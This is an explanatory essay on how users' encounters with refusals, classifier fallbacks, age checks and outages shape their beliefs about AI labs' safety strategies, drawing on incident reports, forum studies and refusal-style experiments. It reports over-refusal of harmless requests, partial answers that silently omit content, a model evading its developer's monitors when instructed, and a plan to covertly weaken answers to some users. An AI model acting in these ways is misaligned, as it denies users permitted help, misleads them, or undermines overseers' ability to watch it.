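# How everyday product friction shapes what people believe about AI labs' safety strategies

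## Which safety measures users meet and which they never see

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. A handful of companies, known as AI labs, build the most capable models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Each lab has an alignment strategy, its overall approach to making its models behave as intended and limiting the harm they can do. This strategy covers everything from the choice of training data to the security of the files that hold the finished model, and customers see little of it. They do see refused requests, answers from a weaker model than the one they picked, and demands for a photo of their passport. It is an open question whether people base their beliefs about a lab's strategy on these experiences, and whether those beliefs affect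 trust and politics.

### Friction, failure and safety

Friction is anything in a product that delays, blocks, degrades or complicates what the user is trying to do, whether or not safety is the reason. Usually somebody put it there. A wrong answer, such as an arithmetic mistake by Claude, doesn't count as friction because it is a failed attempt at the task rather than an obstacle to it.

Prices and usage caps also fit the definition, but they exist because of money or a shortage of computing power, so they aren't part of any alignment strategy. Users can't always tell these limits from safety measures. When Anthropic brought back its Claude Fable 5 model in July 2026, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week and needed paid credits after that. During this time, a safety filter on the same model was also diverting some of their requests. Anthropic's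 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes both restrictions, a few paragraphs apart.

The friction a safety measure causes doesn't show how much it reduces the chance of harm. In the same episode, researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, the technique exposed nothing that weaker models couldn't already do, and the new filter flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one did. Users therefore got more friction for what was probably a small gain in safety. Encrypting model files, by contrast, makes them harder to steal without adding any friction for customers.

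### What a user can feel

The most familiar measure is the refusal, which labs train into the model. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, counts as a refusal any case where the model openly or implicitly fails to engage with a request in the way the context led the user to expect. This includes both saying "I can't help with that" and changing the subject without saying so. One interviewee preferred explicit refusals because she at least knew when they were happening. Partial compliance, where the model answers in general terms but leaves out details that could be used for harm, is even harder to spot.

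Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems, separate from the main model, that screen requests or answers and can block or redirect them. A harmless request that a classifier flags is a false positive, and labs accept some of these on purpose. Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on "a set of requests that we know are likely benign", which it calls the safety margin, so that fewer similar but harmful requests get through. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic later explained that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users.

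When a request to Fable 5 is flagged, it usually falls back to a less capable model, which answers instead. At the launch in June 2026, that model was Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) put the share of sessions affected at under 5%. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus is better than a refusal. That is surely right for most people, though a biologist who had paid for the stronger model might disagree.

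Age checks apply to a user's whole account rather than to individual requests. ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as general topics of conversation and the times of day when the account is active, and it can override the date of birth given at sign-up. If it estimates that the user is under 18, it moves the account to a teen version with tighter limits on violent and sexual content. Adults can undo this by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Soon after the rollout began in January 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in teen mode. Many of them were bothered less by the extra step than by having to hand over more personal details to correct the system's mistake.

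Data retention is a safety measure that businesses notice but most private users will never think about. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on models of that class so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. For firms that require their AI suppliers to store nothing, this is an obstacle even before they start using the model. By September, Anthropic was offering new enterprise safeguards that it told customers would protect them as well as zero retention, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

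Last, users can lose access to a whole model. Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government responded to the Amazon findings by placing export controls on the model, which required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. Someone opening the app on June 13 would have seen that the model was gone, but not that the government had ordered a narrower restriction or that a gap in Anthropic's own systems had led to the full suspension.

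### What leaves no trace in the product

Users never see most of an alignment strategy. OpenAI described this hidden part at length for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Labs test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and Astra could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That put it over a threshold OpenAI calls Critical, which none of the company's earlier models had reached. OpenAI's rules then required it to add safeguards even for its own staff. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of the saved copies of the model, and a set of alignment tests that the model has to pass before anyone at OpenAI can use it. Automated systems also monitor the model's work inside the company and page a human who can stop it. Customers don't see interpretability research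 either, which tries to work out from a model's internals why it produces what it does.

Some hidden safety measures use computing power or slow users down. OpenAI has said that in some launches up to 16% of all computing power went to a background system that reasons about whether outputs break its safety policies. Before Astra's release, Notebookcheck reported that Astra's safeguards would also flag ordinary work, so tasks might slow down, pause or stop. A user who waits an extra minute because of a safeguard has little chance of knowing the reason.

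The chat window can be a poor guide to a lab's safety work, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows. It reports that Astra is less prone than its predecessors to refusing harmless requests and adds fewer judgmental caveats, which regular users may well have noticed. It also reports that Astra raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra's chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers, has become less dependable to monitor, and Astra sometimes managed to evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. The improvement and the setback both matter far more to OpenAI's alignment strategy than the caveats do, and users can't see either in a conversation.

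### One request, from typing to answer

Suppose a nursing student uploads a lecture on poisons to Claude Fable 5.2, the current version, and asks for twenty revision questions.

Anthropic made some of the decisions that affect a public user months before she uses the model. It trained the model to decline certain requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the company also releases models of this class in two forms. The public gets Fable, and vetted partners get Mythos, which is the same model with fewer safeguards.

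When she presses enter, classifiers check her request and everything else the model is about to read, including files, web results and memory. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists toxicology among the subjects likely to trigger them. So her lecturer's slides could cause a block even if her own sentence wouldn't, and she might well blame her wording.

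If a classifier flags the request and she has kept the default settings, Claude Opus 5 answers instead. She sees a notice about the switch and a label naming the model that replied. The conversation stays on Opus until she switches back. Switching back may not help, because the lecture is still in the conversation and could trigger the same classifier again. Opus also has its own safety systems, which can block the request a second time. If she had turned off automatic switching, the conversation would pause instead.

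If the classifiers let the request through, Fable may still decline or leave something out because of its training. A classifier can also cut the answer off halfway. Developers who build Claude into their own software get slightly more information than the user does. Anthropic tells them that a classifier's block and the model's own refusal are both labeled "refusal", with a separate field to identify the classifier.

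After she gets her questions, the company can still use the exchange to look for patterns of misuse, which she wouldn't see. In ChatGPT, the age category attached to her account would have been another safety measure, applied at the start.

### The documents and their readers

Labs explain their safety measures in four main kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards; the one for Fable 5 is 319 pages long. A behaviour specification sets out how models should act. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution. In a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a lab grades how dangerous its models are and sets the safeguards each grade requires. Usage policies list what customers may not do with the product.

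Nobody appears to have measured how many users read any of these. The closest evidence is about security and privacy. Cao, Dong and colleagues interviewed 21 American users for *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026). Fifteen had consulted official documents about security and privacy; 13 had skimmed them and two had asked an AI tool for a summary. The interviewees were mostly daily users talking about their own data, which is more personal than weapons tests, so the share of the public that has opened a system card is presumably far smaller. Fourteen of the 21 had chosen a tool largely for its popularity, and ten of those took popularity as a sign that the tool protected them better.

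Large-sample evidence is available only for privacy policies in general. In Pew Research Center's *Key findings about Americans and data privacy* (2023), a survey of 5,101 US adults, 56% said they always, almost always or often click "agree" without reading the policy, and 18% said they rarely or never do. Reading the terms wouldn't tell AI users much anyway. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms of six AI services as they stood in November 2025. All six providers reserved the right to change the service without notice, and none clearly described what the service would do.

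Name recognition roughly limits how many people could have read a lab's safety documents. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of 1,690 US adults had heard of ChatGPT and 51% of Claude. In a Caltech survey about the companies themselves, 74% of registered voters knew of OpenAI and 47% of Anthropic. Roughly half the country therefore has no basis for an opinion about Anthropic's safety documents.

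Developers may be a different audience. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzes 32,111 model cards (shorter documents of the same family) on the sharing site Hugging Face. It also reports a trial in which the researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none. Weekly downloads rose somewhat afterwards, but the correlation is moderate, and a download doesn't prove that anybody read the card.

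A document can also become widely known when few people have read it. On page 13 of Fable 5's system card, Anthropic disclosed a plan to quietly weaken answers to people who seemed to be building rival models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the immediate outcry, in which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the passage "appalling". People who never opened the card could learn of the plan from those who had, and most of them would have first heard of it as a scandal.

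### The claim in four premises

The idea that product friction shapes beliefs about alignment strategy, with consequences for politics and for the labs themselves, breaks down into four premises:

1. People meet a lab's safety work mainly as friction.
2. They infer the lab's approach from that friction, building what researchers call folk theories.
3. The inference changes how far they trust the lab and whether they support rules for AI safety.
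4. Labs respond by making safety measures less noticeable.

The evidence on documents only partly supports the first premise. It suggests that few people learn about safety work by reading the labs' own accounts, but that doesn't mean they learn about it from friction. Many users may meet hardly any. Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who had used a chatbot for mental health support, and 13 had met a refusal while doing so. Anthropic's figure of under 5% counts sessions rather than people, so it doesn't show how many users ever see a fallback. Fallbacks are also spread very unevenly, so a biologist could see one every day while a novelist might never see one. People who meet no friction may base their view of the lab on the news, or have no view at all.

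The second and third premises depend on each other, because an inference would matter little if it changed nobody's trust or vote. The fourth could be true even if both were false. A lab that loses customers over refusals has a reason to make refusals rarer or harder to notice, whatever those customers believe about alignment.

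## How users explain a refusal or a change in a model

Users who haven't read a lab's documents still form their own explanations when a model refuses a request or changes. Researchers studied such folk theories among users of Facebook and home computers years before chatbots were widely used.

### Folk theories before chatbots

Facebook's news feed shows people only some of their friends' posts, and an algorithm chooses which. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, for *“I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]”* to find out whether they knew this. Twenty-five did not. They thought the feed showed every post, and they blamed missed posts on scrolling too fast or not logging in often enough. The researchers then used a tool they had built to show each person the hidden posts next to the visible ones. Seven people discovered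 that friends they thought never posted had been posting all along. One woman had concluded from a friend's silence that the two of them weren't close. When the researchers wrote to her months later, she had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

Most of the 15 people who already knew about the filter had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group, where Facebook shows how many people each post reaches, knew about it. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference to whether people knew, so apparently someone can see a filter's output for years without suspecting it exists.

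Home computer users have folk theories about security too. *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Wash, 2010) identified eight, four about viruses and four about hackers. People used these theories to choose security software and to justify ignoring expert advice. Their theories did not account for botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, so many people took no steps against them.

DeVito (2021) describes folk theories as lay, socially constructed ideas of how a platform works, which people use to decide what to do on it. "Claude is annoying" is only an opinion, but "Claude refuses because Anthropic is afraid of lawsuits" is a folk theory, and someone who believes it might remove the brand names from a request and try again. Facebook users also acted on their theories. One believed the feed favoured friends she interacted with, so she sometimes deliberately ignored people to make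 their posts go away. The follow-up study, *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, found ten folk theories of the news feed.

An expert's model may reach the same conclusion as a folk theory, but somebody has checked it against the workings of the system or controlled tests. The standard example is the thermostat, from a 1986 study that Quartz retells in *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing "folk theories" about how it works*. Some people think of a thermostat as a switch that keeps a room at a set temperature. Others think of it as a valve, so on a cold morning they turn it all the way up to heat the room faster. The switch theory is right, and an engineer can confirm it by opening the device. But the room gets warm either way, so someone with the valve theory may never learn that it is wrong.

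### One symptom, several causes

In November 2023, a ChatGPT user called Rohit Krishnan complained on X that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, wrote only the first three lines of a table he wanted and wouldn't read a link. OpenAI had "safety-ed GPT-4 sufficiently that its become lazy and incompetent", he wrote, in a post that Digital Trends reproduced. This is a folk theory about a lab's safety work, and it may be correct. But it runs into the attribution problem, because several other causes could have produced much the same results on Krishnan's screen.

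| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it | Who usually has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | The model declines on most attempts and no filter has fired | Developers, in part |
| Safety classifier | A notice in the app, or a flag in the data a developer receives | Users sometimes, developers usually |
| Copyright filter | The block comes while the model is reproducing a published text | Anyone who knows that such filters exist |
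| Cost saving | Internal decisions about computing power | The lab |
| Software bug | The trouble starts on a particular date and affects some servers | The lab |
| Chance | The same request works on another attempt | Anyone |

Even the simplest test, repeating the request, can mislead users. If a bug affects one request in six, a second attempt will often succeed, and the user will attribute the failure to chance.

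OpenAI replied to the complaints about laziness on December 8. It said that it hadn't updated the model since November 11 and that the change "certainly isn't intentional", according to an archived copy of the post (OpenAI, 2023). One user asked how a model could change its behaviour if nobody had changed it. OpenAI answered, in a reply that Search Engine Roundtable reprinted, that the model hadn't changed itself. It said that responses to only some prompts might have got worse, and that customers and staff can take a long time to notice this. The problem may therefore have existed since the November update.

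The company also said that two training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different "personality, writing style, refusal behavior", as CIO Dive reported. If that is right, some changes in how often a model refuses come from chance during training, not from a decision by the lab. In February 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that after an update ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy", according to Fortune (2024). Neither his announcement nor the December posts gave a cause, so Krishnan's theory is neither confirmed nor refuted.

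### Was GPT-4 getting worse?

By the summer of 2023, many AI enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4 had declined since its launch in March. A popular theory was that OpenAI had made it worse to save on computing costs. OpenAI denied this, and people who believed the theory took the denial as gaslighting, according to the commentary *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*.

In July 2023, a study seemed to prove right the users who said GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on several tasks. When asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* brought these figures to a wide readership.

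The test was flawed because all 500 of its numbers were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports a second test with 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". On this view, neither version could do the task, and only the default guess had changed. The commentary distinguishes a model's capabilities, which it acquires in a long and expensive first stage of training, from its behaviour, which developers can alter a great deal through cheap and frequent further training, called fine-tuning.

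Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites to their own test, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. A model that always answered "composite" would score 50%, and the June version did little better. Always answering "prime" would also score 50%, so the March version must have been doing more than that. The two tests probably gave different results because they used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or divisible by five. The commentary used only products of two primes and excluded any with a factor below 30. In March, GPT-4 was probably recognizing the easy composites and guessing at the rest.

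Most of the drop coincided with a change in how the model answered. The researchers had told it to think step by step. In March it did, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June they averaged about four characters, so it was usually answering just yes or no. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a much smaller gap.

So users were right that GPT-4 had changed. The June version also answered fewer sensitive questions and made more formatting mistakes in code. The study doesn't support the theory about costs, though, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors weren't suggesting deliberate degradation. Over the same months, OpenAI's older model GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the prime test, which counts against the idea that the company was quietly making its models worse.

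Safety training remains a plausible cause. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, suggested in Scientific American that OpenAI may have damaged GPT-4's other abilities while trying to make it less offensive or dangerous. OpenAI conceded in July that some tasks might get worse even as most of its measurements improved. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing old flaws now that the novelty had worn off. People also had more need to guess at causes because OpenAI did not provide decent release notes. Willison considered the lack of release notes a bigger problem, since developers were building on a system that changed every few months without explanation.

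### Claude's bad weeks in 2025 and 2026

In August and early September 2025, users of Claude began to get worse answers. Some accused Anthropic of deliberately degrading the model to save money (Willison, 2025). Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), attributed the decline to software bugs and said that the company never intentionally degrades quality "as a result of demand or other factors".

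InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the longer explanation that followed. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31. A wrong setting on some servers corrupted output from Sonnet 4 and two larger models for several days. A bug in a compiler, which translates code into chip instructions, affected the smaller Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, so users with the same complaint could have encountered different bugs, or none of them.

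This explanation comes from Anthropic, and a company that had been saving money would have a reason to blame bugs. But Anthropic gave dates, named the affected models and explained each fault, which makes its account much easier to challenge than a simple denial. None of the three faults was related to safety.

The complaints of spring 2026 concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. They lasted six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), and the symptoms depended on when people used the tool and which features they relied on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product around the model:

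- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of thinking Claude did before answering, from high to medium. Long thinking had made the program look frozen for some users. Anthropic reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it made Claude Code clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, this kept happening on every later turn instead of once, so Claude forgot why it was doing things and repeated itself. The fix came on April 10.
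- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short. One of Anthropic's tests later showed a 3% drop in performance from this, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

A programmer who believed in March that Anthropic was making Claude think less would have been right about the default setting. Anthropic's own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, but it chose that setting for the sake of speed and users' usage limits, and a notice in the product had told people so. She would have been wrong to blame the same decision for Claude's forgetfulness, which was caused by a bug. The bug also probably explains why some people's usage limits ran out faster than expected, which looked from outside like another way to give customers less. Anthropic writes in the same post that it never intentionally degrades its models. Whether the March setting is an exception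 depends on whether a deliberate trade of quality for speed counts as degradation.

Anthropic had trouble finding the causes too. At first it couldn't tell these complaints from the usual ones, and its tests didn't reproduce the problems. Two unrelated experiments then hid the memory bug from its staff, who took more than a week to find it even though they could read the code and server records, which users can't. Anthropic says specific, reproducible examples finally let it identify and fix the problems.

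### The poetry book

In early September 2026, users of the forum Hacker News complained that Claude refused to reproduce song lyrics and do other harmless work. One had tried to convert an old, public-domain book of poems to text and hit a hard block. The AI Downside's *'Responsible AI at Work'* (2026), a round-up of that week's complaints, quotes other users' sarcastic remarks about responsible AI and one user's complaint of "an unacceptable level of paternalism". Alongside these complaints, the block on the poems looked like more prudishness.

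Another commenter wrote that this error appears only when Anthropic detects that Claude is reproducing copyrighted text. The book had entered the public domain in the United States on January 1, 2026, and Anthropic probably hadn't removed it from its list of copyrighted works.

A round-up of complaints can point to a problem but can't show how common it is, and this diagnosis comes from one commenter. Still, it fits the details better than prudishness does, because the error was specific and the copyright had expired recently. The round-up also quotes Anthropic's published statement that such blocks don't reflect its judgments about "the propriety of any content". If the commenter is right, the block came from an outdated list meant to protect copyright and was not evidence of Anthropic's view of poetry or of AI risk.

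The lab could have prevented much of this confusion by naming the filter in the error message. In another complaint from the same week, Claude declined to draw Sonic the Hedgehog and said he was a copyrighted character. The user was annoyed but knew why Claude had refused.

### Three years of complaints about ChatGPT

Individual disputes are weak evidence of how often people complain about refusals compared with other things. A better source is *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. A machine-learning method found recurring themes in the text without a preset list, and an OpenAI model then labeled the posts by theme.

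Complaints and discussions about censorship or content policy made up 5.9% of posts in January 2023 and 5.4% in November 2025, with no statistically significant trend. Frustration or hatred over product updates rose from 2.4% to 7.8% of posts, and posts about ChatGPT failing to follow instructions rose from 1.5% to 4.2%, but neither increase remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 86 themes.

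The share of posts about how language models represent knowledge fell from 3.3% to 1.3%, and that drop held after the correction. Among people asking for help, the share saying that ChatGPT wasn't working as expected grew from 17% to 32%, while "how do I use this" questions became rarer. Users seem to have become more familiar with the product and less curious about how it works, which makes folk theories more likely.

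Some concerns changed with model releases. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about using it for therapy, began to increase after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. In the week after GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025, the forum received about 700 posts a day, up from the usual 125. About 12% of those posts expressed frustration or hatred towards a version of the product, and 11% were about the removal of GPT-4o and the loss of control. People who wrote about ChatGPT as a companion were more than twice as likely as the average poster to mention a recent drop in quality.

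Dai and colleagues counted posts by topic but didn't sort the explanations people gave, so their figures don't show how many users blamed safety for a change they disliked. Reddit users are also younger, more male and better educated than the public, and people post when something feels new or makes them angry. The share of posts about censorship, about 5%, therefore doesn't measure how many ChatGPT users feel censored. Still, if refusals dominated what users thought about OpenAI, more than about 5% of posts would probably mention content restrictions.

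### What developers can check

A private user typically has one product and some screenshots. Developers who send requests to a model through its API, the interface for other software, can gather much better evidence by keeping logs, running the same request a hundred times and comparing the results with a rival model's. They are in roughly the same position as the Facebook page managers, whose figures revealed the filter.

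Repeated runs matter because the same model can answer the same question differently. Chen and colleagues also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites their results as 2.8% and 7.0%. By contrast, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers on one of the mathematical tasks in their study changed between March and June 2023. Chance alone can't plausibly explain a difference that large, but someone with only two screenshots can't make this comparison.

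Comparing products can narrow down the cause. In the spring of 2026, the faults in Claude Code didn't affect the API. A programmer who sent the same task to both and got a better answer from the API would have had good reason to suspect the product around the model rather than the model itself. Anyone with several chatbots can make a similar comparison. The user who wanted a drawing of Sonic also sent the request to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and all three drew him. That shows the refusal was Anthropic's choice rather than a restriction shared by every lab, though it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose differently.

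Developers can also miss a change in a model, because a provider can put a new version behind an old API name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues in which this seems to have happened. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI offers fixed versions, called snapshots, but in 2023 it kept them for only a few months.

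Most people who complained about Claude Code were presumably programmers. Some of them gave Anthropic the examples it needed, but Anthropic worked out the causes. Developers are much better than lay users at establishing that a model has changed, but their explanations of why are usually still folk theories, though better informed. Anthropic's API labels classifier blocks, so developers at least don't have to guess whether a classifier caused a refusal.

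### How much one refusal says about a lab

A user who follows the folk theories might judge a lab's safety programme by a refusal. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, how far she should change her belief about the programme depends on how much more often the refusal would happen if that belief were true than if it were false.

Take some invented numbers. She starts out thinking it equally likely that the lab has a serious safety programme and that it is careless. Serious labs wrongly refuse 4% of harmless requests of a certain kind, and careless labs refuse 2%. The model now refuses one of hers. Her new belief that the lab is serious should be

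(0.5 × 0.04) / (0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.67

or 67%, up from 50%. If both kinds of lab refuse 3%, the same calculation gives 50% and she has learned nothing. It makes no difference how annoying the refusal was.

The attribution problem lowers the 67%. Suppose copyright filters, bugs and bad luck block another 3% of harmless requests at both kinds of lab, and she can't tell those blocks from the others. The rates are then 7% and 5%, and one refusal raises her estimate only to 58%.

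Keeping count of refusals doesn't help much. If she logs 100 unrelated requests and sees four refusals, each refusal counts in favour of a serious programme, but each of the 96 ordinary answers counts slightly against it. At the earlier refusal rates of 4% for the serious lab and 2% for the careless one, she ends up about 69% confident that the programme is serious, hardly more than after the single refusal. Refusals that other people post online are weaker evidence still. If each lab handled a million such requests, the serious one would wrongly refuse 40,000 and the careless one 20,000, and either number is more than enough for a viral screenshot.

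All this assumes that serious labs refuse more. They might refuse less, because a lab that works harder on safety may also get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. OpenAI reported fewer needless refusals from GPT-6 Astra while adding safeguards inside the company. If the rates were reversed, with the serious lab refusing 2% and the careless one 4%, the same refusal would lower her belief from 50% to 33%. Without knowing which kind of lab refuses more, she can't tell whether a refusal should raise or lower her belief.

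The link between a chatbot's refusals and its developer's safety strategy is even weaker for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Much of the work to prevent these happens where users can't see it. Whether a lab does this work well or neglects it, its chatbot could still refuse requests for song lyrics. OpenAI's remark about training runs also suggests the link is weak, since a lab can get different refusal behaviour by accident without changing its strategy.

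A refusal is better evidence of how a lab handles a particular danger when it comes from a measure aimed at that danger. A biologist who runs into Claude Fable 5's filters can reasonably infer that Anthropic is trying to prevent misuse of biology. But she can't tell from this how well the filters would stop someone determined to get past them, or how carefully Anthropic tests whether the model itself behaves as intended.

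## What experiments show about refusals, pleasant answers and trust

Few people use Bayes' rule to interpret a refusal, so we need experiments to learn how refusals affect them. Researchers have published a good number of these since 2024, but most asked people what they thought of an answer, and very few asked about the lab.

### Four reactions that studies mix up

Suppose a chatbot refuses to tell a woman whether she can take two painkillers together. She may be dissatisfied with the answer. She may also trust the model less and expect its next answer to be worse. She may trust the company less if she thinks it puts its legal position ahead of its customers. But the refusal could also make her think the product is safer, because a chatbot that refuses a harmless question presumably refuses dangerous ones too.

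Trust usually means a willingness to be vulnerable to someone because one expects good intentions or behaviour from them. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) distinguishes this state of mind from trustworthiness, which is whether the chatbot deserves to be trusted. Questionnaires measure only the state of mind, and they can leave it unclear who or what is being trusted. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how a chatbot's warmth affects reliance on it, asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "I can trust AI chatbots". The average answer was 3.43 out of 7, which reflects trust in chatbots in general rather than in any one model or company.

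People who fill in questionnaires may not keep these things apart either. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 Americans rate an AI system on 13 items covering its warmth, competence and usefulness, their trust in it, and whether they meant to use it in future. The answers rose and fell together so closely that the researchers averaged them into one score. People may form a single overall impression of a chatbot, or they may just give similar marks to every item.

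### Five ways to answer an awkward question

The most detailed comparison of refusal styles comes from Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*. They recruited 480 people in the United States and had each of them put eight questions to a chatbot, which gave 3,840 ratings of question-and-answer pairs. Each question came with a motive for the participant to adopt. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, was either a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or a person looking for jokes to reuse offensively. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance with GPT-4o, in five styles:

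- **Direct refusal:** the chatbot declines and gives no reason.
- **Explained refusal:** it declines and gives a reason.
- **Redirection:** it declines but offers related, safer information.
- **Partial compliance:** it gives a general answer without mentioning what it leaves out.
- **Full compliance:** it answers the question.

After each answer, participants filled in ten seven-point scales, most of which measured satisfaction with that answer. The scale closest to measuring trust in the model was how likely they were to keep using the chatbot. The averages below are derived from the researchers' regression, a statistical model of how each style changed the ratings.

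| Style of answer | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | Willingness to use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 | 3.30 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 | 3.24 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 | 2.51 |

Partial compliance did less than half as much damage as a direct refusal on all of these measures. It also scored slightly higher for transparency than an explained refusal, although it hides the fact that something is missing. People can't penalize an omission they haven't noticed, so this score reflects how open the answer looked. This matters because labs now train some models to give partial answers.

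In an earlier experiment by Wester and colleagues, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI in 2024, roughly 105 participants similarly found brief denials more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than denials that gave more information or suggested an alternative. This study, too, measured reactions to answers, not trust in a company.

The motive that Zheng and colleagues assigned to participants had almost no effect on satisfaction or ethical judgments. The style of the answer explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found it, while the motive explained 0.04%. Participants preferred full answers even when their assigned motive was harmful.

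Zheng and colleagues also conclude that people with malicious motives took refusals worse than people with harmless ones, but their regression doesn't support this. For one group of participants, the chatbot answered harmless requests fully and refused malicious ones. For the other group, it did the reverse. Group is therefore determined by motive and type of answer, and a regression that includes all three can't separate their effects. Only the combined effects can be interpreted. By that measure, people with harmless motives apparently minded a flat refusal more, as one would expect. Compared with a harmless request that got a full answer, satisfaction was 3.94 points lower when the chatbot flatly refused a harmless request and 3.28 points lower when it flatly refused a malicious one. For partial answers, the two combined effects are almost identical.

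Role-play is a weak substitute for a real motive, though, because someone pretending to be a fraudster loses nothing when a chatbot refuses. The researchers also couldn't confirm that people stayed in character. The questions were mild, too. One was about the benefits of a balanced diet, and participants in the malicious role were supposed to want the answer for a misleading advertisement. Hardly anyone would expect a refusal there, so the results may not apply to requests about poisons or explosives, where more people might accept one.

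Zheng and colleagues also tested the five styles on GPT-4o acting as a judge and on five reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give higher-scoring ones. These scorers often ranked partial compliance last among the refusal styles, and several ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. Nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal. A lab that relied on such scores would train its model to refuse in the ways people like least.

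### Votes and abandoned conversations

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Pasch (2025) analyzed about 50,000 of these votes. Kireyev (2026), summarizing the analysis in *RAW*, reports that refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's chance of winning from 36% to 8%. The 36% rate is below half because voters can also declare a tie.

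A Chatbot Arena vote measures satisfaction with one answer relative to another, which puts refusals at a disadvantage because the other answer may contain exactly what the voter wanted. Pasch also did not adjust for the kinds of request that models refuse. Outside Chatbot Arena, someone who gets a refusal usually has no other answer to compare it with, and has to decide whether to carry on.

Kireyev measured that decision by searching public logs of conversations with 15 models. He looked for nearly identical requests that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes granted, and compared how often the user then sent another message. He also adjusted statistically for the content and riskiness of each request, which let him use the rest of the logs. Some models appeared in two sets of logs, and 13 combinations of model and log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them,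 a refusal lowered the chance of another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The biggest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. For the January 2024 version, the drop was 9.8 points.
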